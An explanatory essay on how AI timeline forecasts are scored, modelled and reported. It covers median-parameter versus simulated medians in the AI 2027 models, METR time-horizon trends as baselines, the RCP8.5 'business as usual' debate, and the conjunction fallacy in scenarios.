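| Milestone arrives on 1 January | Confident (4 years wide) | Invented forecast (28.6 years wide) | Vague (100 years wide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 24 | 35.8 | 100 |
| 2032 | 4 | 28.6 | 100 |
| 2036 | 24 | 28.6 | 100 |
| 2040 | 64 | 28.6 | 100 |

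The confident forecaster does best in three of the four rows, so a single outcome is weak evidence about whose confidence was justified. On average, though, forecasters score best by reporting the interval they believe. Moving the late end of the interval one year later always adds one point to the penalty, but removes ten if the milestone comes later still. The move therefore helps on average as long as the chance of that is above 10%, which puts the best late end at the 90th percentile. The same reasoning puts the early end at the 10th.

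Someone who believes the invented forecast would therefore expect to do best by reporting its interval. If we count any milestone that hasn't arrived by 2127 as arriving then, that interval's expected score is about 73, compared with 98 for the confident interval and 100 for the vague one.

Timeline forecasts can look too late when they are checked early, because an early arrival is visible at once, while an interval that ends in 2057 may take until 2057 to score. Suppose someone makes a hundred well-calibrated forecasts and checks them before any of the median dates. Every milestone that has arrived will have come before its median, so the forecaster's dates will seem far too late. A fair test has to include the milestones that haven't arrived, or use questions with a fixed date, such as an AI system's test score at the end of next year.

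### How past ranges and odds turned out

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress so far. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that entrants in a 2021 contest run by the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt greatly underestimated progress on two difficult benchmarks, and that a follow-up contest had the same result.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a more detailed picture. Between June and October 2022, it collected forecasts from 169 people, as described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the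 experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

We can score these forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecast scores 0 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84. One such miss proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. But the superforecasters also gave only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results on three other AI benchmarks. The chance of all four results would be about 1 in 32,000 if the questions were independent, but faster progress in language models generally would have affected them all, so it is fairer to treat them as one large surprise than as four.

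The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they don't always underestimate new technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured 0.01 million.

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). For three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome was inside his interval or on course to be. For the other two, progress was much faster than he predicted. In 2025, he had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

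Whether three out of five is a bad result depends on the probability attached to the intervals, which Todd doesn't give. If they were 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about 26% of the time. If they were 90% intervals, this would happen about 8% of the time, and if they were 50% intervals, three out of five is slightly better than expected. A larger sample would be more informative. Twelve out of 20 is the same rate, but a calibrated forecaster with 80% intervals would do that badly or worse only about 3% of the time, provided the questions were independent.

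Todd also describes a December 2024 survey in which AI researchers' median date for AI solving a Millennium Prize-class mathematics problem was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these problems in September 2026. Such comparisons make forecasters look slow because the question could be settled this soon only if the solution came early. Even so, Todd had given such a solution only a 7% chance by the end of 2027 and calls that estimate "woefully off".

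Other forecasters did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The group's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too high on a software engineering benchmark and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity one. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. The forecasts covered only about a year, which probably helped.

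A range can also contain the actual date when its central estimate is wrong. Using results up to October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would match superforecasters on its ForecastBench test in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. The institute later published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which came out in July 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That was about four months before the central date and well inside the interval.

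These results are a reason to check whether the early end of an AI forecast is early enough, but they are much weaker evidence about whose AGI date to believe. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as people who expected them later, which gives some support to Ord's habit of treating the two groups as equals. The 2022 tournament likewise found no clear link between short-term accuracy and views about long-term risk. Its next questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance in 2022 and the experts 9%.

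## A model's output and its authors' own forecast

Many timeline forecasts start from a mathematical model. One model can give two different middle dates for the same milestone, and its authors may not believe either date.

In a median-parameter run, the forecaster sets every uncertain input, or parameter, to its median and runs the model once to get a date. To get the simulated median, the forecaster runs the model thousands of times with varying inputs and takes the middle date. Forecasters then usually adjust for whatever the model leaves out or may get wrong, and the result is their all-things-considered forecast. When the AI Futures Project set out its past and current forecasts in January 2026, it listed all three kinds of date separately and noted that a median-parameter run can give a date far from the simulated median.

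### Running a model many times

The usual way to get a distribution out of a model is Monte Carlo simulation, which works like this:

1. Choose a probability distribution for each uncertain input, such as how quickly AI systems are improving.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
3. Run the model with those values, and record the date on which it reaches the milestone (or that it never does).
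4. Repeat this thousands of times.
5. Put the dates in order. The middle one is the simulated median, and the other percentiles come from the same list.

With 10,000 runs, the share of runs in which the milestone arrives by a given date is usually within one percentage point of what an unlimited number would give. More runs shrink that error, but they can't correct a badly chosen input or supply a missing one. The spread of dates reflects only the uncertainty the forecaster entered. If the forecaster fixes an input at a single value, the simulation treats that value as certain.

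Running a model once with every input set to its median is much quicker than running a full simulation, and sometimes it gives the same date as the simulation's median. The two dates match if the model has only one uncertain input and a higher value always means a later date. They also match if the model only multiplies independent lognormal inputs, because the logarithms of those inputs add up to another normal distribution. But many models add up right-skewed durations, which makes the two dates differ.

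### Ten stages in a row

Suppose a milestone requires ten stages of work, done one after another. Each stage takes a year on average, and its length follows a gamma distribution with shape 2, a right-skewed curve often used for waiting times. (It is the distribution of the total wait for two random events in a row, each taking six months on average.) The stages are independent, so a delay in one doesn't affect how long the others take.

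The most likely length of a single stage is 0.5 years, the median is 0.84 years and the mean is 1 year.

| | Sum over the ten stages | True value for the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 5 years | 9.5 years |
| Median | 8.4 years | 9.8 years |
| Mean | 10 years | 10 years |

A planner who assumes the most likely length for every stage of a project will expect to finish in five years, but the chance of finishing that soon is about 0.3%. A run with every parameter set to its median gives 8.4 years, but the project has only a 25% chance of finishing by then, not 50%.

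Only the means add up correctly. A stage can overrun its median by years but can't finish more than ten months ahead of it, and with ten stages it's very likely that some will overrun badly. The total's distribution is also much more symmetrical than any one stage's, so its mode and median are close to its mean. A gamma distribution with shape *k* and scale *θ* has mean *kθ* and mode (*k* − 1)*θ*. Here *θ* is half a year, and going from one stage to ten raises *k* from 2 to 20, which moves the mode from 0.5 years to 9.5.

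The error can also go the other way. Suppose the ten pieces of work are rival approaches, and the milestone arrives as soon as any one of them succeeds. With the same distributions, the median-parameter run gives ten months, while the true median is two and a half months.

### Delays with a common cause

Real delays are rarely independent. A shortage of chips or money would probably slow every stage at once.

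In the extreme case, all ten stages are exactly the same length, so the total is ten times the length of one stage. Its mode is then 5 years and its median 8.4, which are the results of adding up the stages' modes and medians. The mean is still 10. The chance of finishing within five years rises from 0.3% to 26%, and the 80% interval widens from 7.3–13 years to 2.7–19.4 years. Even a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of stages nearly doubles the standard deviation of the total, from 2.2 years to 4.3.

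Someone who wrongly assumes independence will therefore publish a range that is too narrow at both ends. But choosing the correlations also takes judgement. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, AI that improves quickly at coding also tends to improve quickly at choosing experiments. In 17% of all runs, and 35% of those that reach the superhuman coder milestone in 2027, AI research, once automated, speeds itself up at least as sharply as in the group's previous model. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that early arrival and fast progress afterwards go together. He pointed out that if the milestone comes late, companies will have far more computing power by then, which could make the next steps extremely fast.

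### Seven dates for a superhuman coder

The group's scenario *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 with two timeline models for the superhuman coder. The simpler one extended a trend that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found in "time horizons". A system's time horizon is the length of the coding tasks it can usually complete, measured by how long they take people. The other model, "benchmarks and gaps", estimated when AI would reach the top of a research benchmark and how long it would take to get from there to real-world work.

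The AI Futures Project gives seven dates for this milestone, some of them in its later *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2025). The dates from the model all use Lifland's parameters.

| What the date is | Date |
|---|---|
| Time-horizon model, median-parameter run, accelerating trend | January 2027 |
| The *AI 2027* story | March 2027 |
| Time-horizon model, simulated median | August 2027 |
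| Kokotajlo's own median | 2028 |
| Time-horizon model, median-parameter run, steady trend | September 2028 |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model, simulated median | December 2028 |
| Lifland's own median | 2030 |

The time-horizon model has two median-parameter runs because one of its inputs, the type of trend, has no middle value. Time horizons either double at a steady pace, or each doubling takes less time than the last. The forecasters gave the accelerating trend a 45% chance. A single run can use only one trend, and the choice changes the forecast date by 20 months. A simulation with many runs can include both trends in proportion to their probabilities.

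### Titotal's critique

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of these models. Much of it was about modelling choices, such as how much weight to give the accelerating trend. But titotal also argued that the presentation made the forecast look more rigorous than it was, and that a casual reader who saw the data and graphs would think the results were well-founded extrapolation.

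The clearest example was a graph of rising time horizons that the authors had published with the scenario and shared on social media. It looked like output from the model, but the authors had drawn it with a simpler formula to illustrate the story. In their reply to titotal, they apologised and said they had since found a bug in the curve. Even among simulated runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the story does, the published curve was at the edge of the range. They thought titotal made too much of the graph, partly because its curve rose faster during 2025 than the model's central run, so comparing new AI systems with it had understated the support for their forecast.

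Titotal also objected that the write-up showed a curve fitted to benchmark scores, while the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. The authors agreed that they hadn't made this clear and rewrote the passage, but they defended using judgement to adjust a fitted curve when there is reason to distrust the curve. Another complaint was that every simulation started from the same present-day time horizon, although METR's measurement of it was uncertain. The authors thought varying the starting point would be reasonable but wouldn't change the result much.

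The errors mattered more than any of this. Fixing the main error titotal found moved the simulated median nine months later. All the corrections together, including those from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Readers could not have detected the errors from the original spread of dates, because every run contained them.

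The authors replied that they had never asked anyone to trust the model completely, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That is a fair defence of building the model, but it doesn't answer the complaint about presentation. They partly conceded this by adding a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and involves high levels of uncertainty".

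Lifland's own forecast held up better than the model's original one. He had put his median at 2030 partly because he suspected the model was wrong in ways he couldn't name, and the corrected model gave a date within months of his. That agreement doesn't show that his forecast was accurate. In its November 2026 update, the group forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, will likely arrive during 2027. If it does, the uncorrected date of August 2027 will have been closer than the corrected one.

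### Lifland's adjustments in December 2025

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, run with Lifland's parameters, gave a median of late 2030 for Automated Coder and a 90th percentile of 2062. Lifland's all-things-considered forecast had a median of mid-2032, a 10th percentile of mid-2027 and a 90th percentile of 2085. His adjustments lengthened the median wait by about a third and the 90th-percentile wait by about 60%, so he added most of the extra uncertainty at the late end of the range.

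His main reason was again unknown limitations and mistakes. He allowed less for them than he had in April because the group had tested the new model much more thoroughly. His other reason was training data. The model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, and he guessed that a shortage would delay things a bit, at least where AI-generated data is a poor substitute.

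A general argument also supports widening the late tail of a model like this one. The group's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's trend covers only a few years, but some simulated runs extend it into the 2050s and beyond.

How a forecaster adjusts a model's output for one milestone is a poor guide to how they will adjust it for the next. Lifland was more cautious than his model about Automated Coder, but his January 2026 median for TED-AI was January 2035, a year and a half earlier than the model's. He thought the model underestimated the speed of progress after Automated Coder because it left out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

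Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the distribution. He mostly deferred to the model despite his intuition that Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away, but he was nervous about how heavily it relied on METR's trend. With his parameters, replacing the accelerating trend with a steady one moved the date five years later, to 2034, though a steady trend at the faster pace of recent doublings gave 2030. He also disclosed that he had private information pointing to somewhat earlier dates, though readers can't check that information.

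Some newspapers that compared the group's old most likely year with a newer date also attributed the newer date to the wrong person. The date came from the model's website, which displayed a median-parameter run with Lifland's parameters and labeled it as such. According to the AI Futures Project, the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* presented this model output as Kokotajlo's own view. The group then switched the website's default to Kokotajlo's parameters. This fixed the attribution, but his parameters gave an earlier date, so the switch alone would have made the forecast look more urgent to a returning visitor.

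### Three methods and three authors

By August 2026 the group had two more ways to estimate how capable an Automated Coder must be. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which its authors prefer, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster a company's programmers work with AI.

The simplest version of the uplift method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* needs only three inputs. It assumes that uplift minus 1, the speed that AI adds, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at Automated Coder. The added speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts Automated Coder in May 2028, counting from mid-August 2026.

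The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 in a survey, which may well be too high. If we change only this input, the result is May 2029 with an uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 with an uplift of 4.

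Kokotajlo's own median was November 2027, six months earlier than the date the simple model gave with his median parameters. His median came from the full model, in which each author weights the time-horizon, revenue and uplift methods. With his inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date, which he took as a reason to be slightly more confident. It's a weak reason, because he chose the inputs for every method and the rest of the model is the same each time. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards parameters that confirmed their existing views. They had tried to set their parameters before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's results when he set his uplift parameters.

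The forecasts differed far more between authors than between methods. Halstead's median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, more than two years after Kokotajlo's. A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were no closer together even though the forecast dates were approaching. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. The November update has since replaced these forecasts.

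Models from different groups have disagreed by more. As of December 2025, Epoch AI's GATE model gave 2034 for AGI with its median parameters. Davidson's older Full Takeoff Model originally gave 2040. Newer data on computing power and algorithms moved its date to the late 2020s or early 2030s, up to a decade or so earlier, with no change to the model's structure.

### What to publish with the date

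A forecaster who publishes a date from a model should say what kind of date it is and whose parameters produced it. "The model predicts 2030" leaves out both. If the date comes from a median-parameter run, the forecaster should give the simulated median beside it, because readers will assume that any central date means even odds of the event happening by then.

A forecast should also give the forecaster's own median alongside the model's output, with the size and direction of each large adjustment. Halstead did this clearly in August. With his parameters, the model gave Automated Coder a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. He also said that unreliable reasoning and poor alignment might hold AI coders back, but noted that the uplift trend should already reflect this. Adjusting for it in full would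 have counted the problem twice.

Readers can make a similar mistake by averaging a model's date with its author's, as if the two were separate opinions. The author's forecast already takes the model into account, so averaging mainly undoes part of the author's adjustments. A complete report of Lifland's Automated Coder forecast could have been this short: "With Lifland's parameters, the December 2025 model gives even odds by late 2030. His own even-odds date is mid-2032, mainly because he expects the model to contain mistakes and thinks training data may run short."

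## What "baseline" can mean

Many claims about AI progress are comparisons. Someone reports that a laboratory is moving "twice as fast", or that a scenario is "well above the baseline", and readers can't judge either claim without knowing what the comparison is with. People who write about AI use "baseline" for at least five reference cases:

- **No further progress:** AI stays as capable as it is today. An economist could use this baseline to ask how existing models would affect employment if companies kept adopting them but nobody built a better one. The "slow" scenario in some forecasting surveys also works as a floor, though a higher one.
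- **A continuing trend:** some measured quantity keeps growing at its past rate, such as the length of the software tasks that AI can complete.
- **Unchanged policy:** governments keep their present laws or carry out their present plans. The US Congressional Budget Office projects the federal budget on this assumption.
- **The forecaster's central expectation:** what the forecaster thinks will happen, usually the median.
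- **An outside reference forecast:** someone else's published forecast, which a writer uses as a yardstick. Economists' standard forecasts of GDP often play this part, and so does the scenario *AI 2027*.

A baseline can be a forecaster's central expectation, which is a claim about the future. It can also be an assumption, such as a continuing trend or an unchanged policy, that the forecaster may think is unlikely to hold.

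### One result against four baselines

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast METR's time horizon for the end of the year. The best model then succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person five hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the trend since 2019 implied a time horizon of just under 20 hours by December. She suspected that progress had sped up, so she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

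Suppose the year had ended at 22 hours.

| Baseline for the end of 2026, as seen in January | Time horizon | A result of 22 hours would be |
|---|---|---|
| No further progress | about 5 hours | far above |
| Trend since 2019 | just under 20 hours | slightly above |
| Cotra's median | 24 hours | slightly below |
| Trend since 2023 | about 40 hours | far below |

A journalist could have written that AI was beating its trend, falling short of expectations or slowing sharply, and cited a baseline to support each story.

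Progress was faster than that. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra called her software engineering forecasts much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate alone couldn't show which of the higher baselines the model had passed.

### METR's trend as a baseline

METR hires skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success, which falls as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human time, at which this curve crosses 50%. When an agent succeeds, it usually works several times faster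 than a person.

The curve is logistic, and one way to write it is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

To turn the trend into a baseline, a forecaster assumes that *h* keeps doubling at a fixed rate. But METR's data support several rates, depending on the start date and the set of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Changing the set of tasks cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

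METR's latest measurements are from 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, drawing on reporting by The Information, that the newest models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

Suppose we want to know when the time horizon will reach 2,000 hours, or one working year. From 40 hours on 20 November, it has to grow by a factor of 50, which takes log₂(50) ≈ 5.6 doublings.

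| Doubling time | A working year by |
|---|---|
| 89 days (since 2024) | April 2028 |
| 3.6 months (reported in November 2026) | July 2028 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | November 2028 |
| 196 days (since 2019) | November 2029 |

So "if the trend continues" covers dates 20 months apart. Sampling error adds to this spread. The 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 107 to 161 days, which gives dates from July 2028 to May 2029. The starting point is also uncertain. METR warned that its earlier tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and in January it had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks; the rest were estimates. The November task set includes longer tasks, but the update's full title still says that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

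Claims of acceleration need a reference period. METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, and that METR thought the ratio could be from 1.3 to 3. METR also cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the acceleration is a return to an older pace.

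### Naam's objection

In November 2026, Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that charts like METR's badly overstate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI and Google had published figures on how often AI agents succeed at their own researchers' tasks. At 80% success, those figures give a time horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Naam had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave time horizons 41 and 33 times as long, and those in the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times as long.

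Some of the gap comes from METR's method. By METR's own account, its human times are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project, and its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most real work lacks. Naam accepts that familiarity alone could make an expert up to ten times faster, which would leave a gap of three or four times. Some of that remainder may come from the extrapolation, because Naam's benchmark figures are converted from a general capability score, not measured directly.

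A constant gap would only add a delay of about a year and a half at the November pace, since factors of 33 and 41 are a little over five doublings. Naam makes the more serious claim that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

OpenAI's own summary sounds quite different. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Both accounts can be right. If we fit METR's type of curve to these figures, the 50% time horizon rises from about 50 minutes to two and a quarter hours, doubling about every five months, while the 80% time horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The curve has become flatter (*k* falls from 1.0 to 0.66), so the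 80% time horizon has gone from a quarter of the 50% one to an eighth. This is a rough calculation from two task lengths, and the 80% time horizons are well below both, but the 16-minute figure is close to Naam's.

We would expect a flat curve if AI is good at some kinds of work and bad at others. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. An agent that often fails at some kinds of short task will have a short 80% time horizon, even if it can complete long tasks of other kinds.

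Naam's argument is a good reason not to read METR's trend as a forecast of what AI will do unsupervised in a company. It is weaker evidence that AI research isn't speeding up, since agents can help researchers without being 80% reliable. METR attributed roughly 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

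Progress can look fast or slow against the same reference forecast, depending on what is being compared. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. In November, Eli Lifland, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, wrote that METR's estimate for Anthropic would put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of that scenario. Naam compares the length of real tasks and finds the world far behind the scenario.

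### Unchanged policy

The Congressional Budget Office has to assume in its baseline that US tax and spending laws will generally stay as they are, including any expiry dates. It presents the baseline as a benchmark for judging new laws and doesn't claim that Congress will leave the law alone. For years the baseline showed the 2017 tax cuts ending after 2025, although many politicians wanted to extend them.

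The choice of baseline can change whether a bill seems to cost money or save it. In June 2025, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Senate's tax and spending bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years compared with current law. Senate Republicans preferred a baseline in which the expiring tax cuts continued. The office estimated that the same bill would reduce deficits by about $0.5 trillion compared with that baseline.

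The International Energy Agency's stated-policies scenario includes current law and some policies that governments have put forward but not yet adopted. In November 2026 the agency projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under this scenario, roughly double their use in 2025. The scenario's name refers only to government policy, but the projection also depends on how much computing AI companies will want and how quickly power companies can connect new sites. It could therefore be badly wrong even if every government did what it had said.

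In AI timelines, the nearest equivalent to a current-law baseline is the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development. Forecasters should spell out what that assumption includes. A current-law baseline includes a law that has passed but isn't yet in force, but not a treaty that governments have only discussed.

### How a high-emissions pathway became "business as usual"

Climate scientists have long argued about a baseline that many people mistook for a forecast. Around 2011, modellers completed four standard pathways for greenhouse gases so that research groups could run their climate models on the same inputs. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for its extra heating in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. It combined a large population, slow technological progress and heavy coal use with no climate policy. Keywan Riahi and colleagues developed it, and their paper's title describes it as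 a scenario of "comparatively high" emissions.

RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy, so "business as usual" seemed a natural name for it. Researchers could set it against a low pathway to compare a world that cut emissions with one that didn't. But emissions could vary widely without climate policy, and RCP8.5 was near the top of the range. By 2019, a sizeable share of recent studies of climate impacts had used it. Hausfather (2019) pointed out in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* that calling it "business as usual" suggested it was a likely outcome if the world made no concerted effort to cut emissions.

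In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (January 2020), Hausfather and Peters asked researchers to stop presenting RCP8.5, the worst-case emissions scenario, as the most likely one. RCP8.5 required about five times as much coal use by the end of the century, while many energy forecasts expected coal use to stay roughly flat. They thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5. A plan that holds warming to 2°C therefore prevents nearly three degrees of warming if the baseline is RCP8.5, but only about one degree if the baseline is existing policies.

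The climate scientist Michael Mann replied the same day in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading* (2020). He objected that a newspaper article dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had already relied heavily on a similar piece by Hausfather. His worry about how people will use a lower baseline is reasonable, but it doesn't make the higher baseline more likely.

Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 more directly later in 2020, arguing that the world's cumulative carbon dioxide emissions had closely followed it. This supports using the pathway for the near term but is much weaker evidence about 2100, because the pathways differ most late in the century. By the same test, two newer pathways with lower emissions fit the near-term figures much better than RCP8.5's successor did.

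RCP8.5 can be useful even if it is unlikely. An engineer designing a sea wall may want to know what a very bad case looks like. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) treated as separate questions whether RCP8.5 represents business as usual and who should use it. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt wrote in *BAU wow wow* (2020) that he would be happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but didn't consider that a very substantive change. Dropping the phrase wouldn't alter any climate model's results, but it would help readers who mistook an extreme case for the expected one.

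### Assumed, possible or likely

Mowshowitz gave a similar warning about AI in November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic. He worried that some people were treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it was only a possibility. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slowed development down. But he thought anyone who gave superintelligence in 2027 a negligible chance was clearly mistaken.

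The AI Futures Project's central expectation for 2027 is a Superhuman AI Researcher, but the more demanding TED-AI may not be its central expectation for that year. "Superintelligence in 2027 is the baseline" could therefore be a fair report of one forecast, an overstatement of another, or the assumption behind an emergency plan.

One possible rule is that anyone who publishes a baseline should state its assumptions and say whether they think it is likely. The climate case shows why both are needed. RCP8.5's developers published their assumptions in detail, but readers inferred the scenario's likelihood from a label.

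Calling a baseline "likely" needs some care, because an exact path almost never comes true. It is more useful to give the chance that the outcome will be above or below the baseline. Interpolating between Cotra's percentiles gives about a 60% chance of a time horizon above the long-run trend, so she could have written: "If the trend since 2019 continues, the time horizon will be just under 20 hours at the end of 2026. I think there's about a 60% chance that it will be longer."

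The rule is harder to follow for policy baselines, because what governments do may depend on what the projection shows. An agency that warns of a shortage may prompt laws that prevent the shortage. Forecasters in that position can reasonably decline to give a probability, as long as they say so.

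## Choosing and labelling scenarios

A scenario describes one way events could unfold, with or without a probability attached. It can be a table of numbers or a long story, like *AI 2027*. Many readers mistook RCP8.5, a high-emissions climate scenario, for a forecast, and people make the same mistake with AI scenarios.

A scenario describes only one of the possibilities that a forecast covers, even if the writer sets it at one of the forecast's percentiles. In the invented forecast, the 10th percentile is September 2028. A story set in that month has less than a 10% chance of coming true, because the 10% covers every way the milestone could arrive by then, and the story describes only one of them.

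Astral Codex Ten suggested thinking of *AI 2027* as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a 20% chance that AI would develop at least that quickly. The percentile doesn't give the chance that China would steal the leading American company's AI model, as happens in the story.

Planners can use a scenario as a stress test by assuming it happens and checking whether their plan would still work. An unlikely scenario can make a good stress test if the plan would fail badly in it and the fix is cheap. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five stories for British policymakers, is mainly for stress-testing. The office also calls the set a "shared baseline", meaning a common starting point for government departments. It doesn't expect any one of the five to come true as written.

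### Every detail lowers the odds

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which the first happens. For a story with several events, the rule is

P(story) = P(first event) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two) × …

Suppose a scenario has ten events, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The whole scenario then has a 0.8¹⁰ chance of happening, or about 11%. If each event has a 50% chance instead, the scenario's chance falls to about one in a thousand.

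People often judge a detailed scenario to be more probable than a broader one that includes it. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students which statement was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, but 85% chose it. When another group was asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% still chose the second. Even among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% rated the second statement as more likely.

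The same thing happens with forecasts. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students about events in 1983. Half of them estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of a California earthquake that would cause a flood that deadly. The average answers (geometric means) were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood.

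Professionals did no better when Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference that July. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high.

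Linda's description fits a feminist much better than a bank teller, so adding "feminist" makes the statement sound more like her. With stories about the future, Tversky and Kahneman think the main cause of the error is a plausible link between events. People can more easily judge how likely a diplomatic break would be *if* the Soviet Union invaded Poland than estimate the chance of both. The first probability is high, and it raises their estimate of the second.

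In the two forecasting experiments, nobody saw both versions of a question. The averages are inconsistent, but we can't tell from logic alone which was wrong. Perhaps the students who read only about a flood forgot that an earthquake could cause one, and 2.2% was too low. Similarly, a story about AI can help a forecaster by showing a route to the milestone that they had overlooked. The forecaster should then raise the probability of the milestone, while still giving the story a lower one. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

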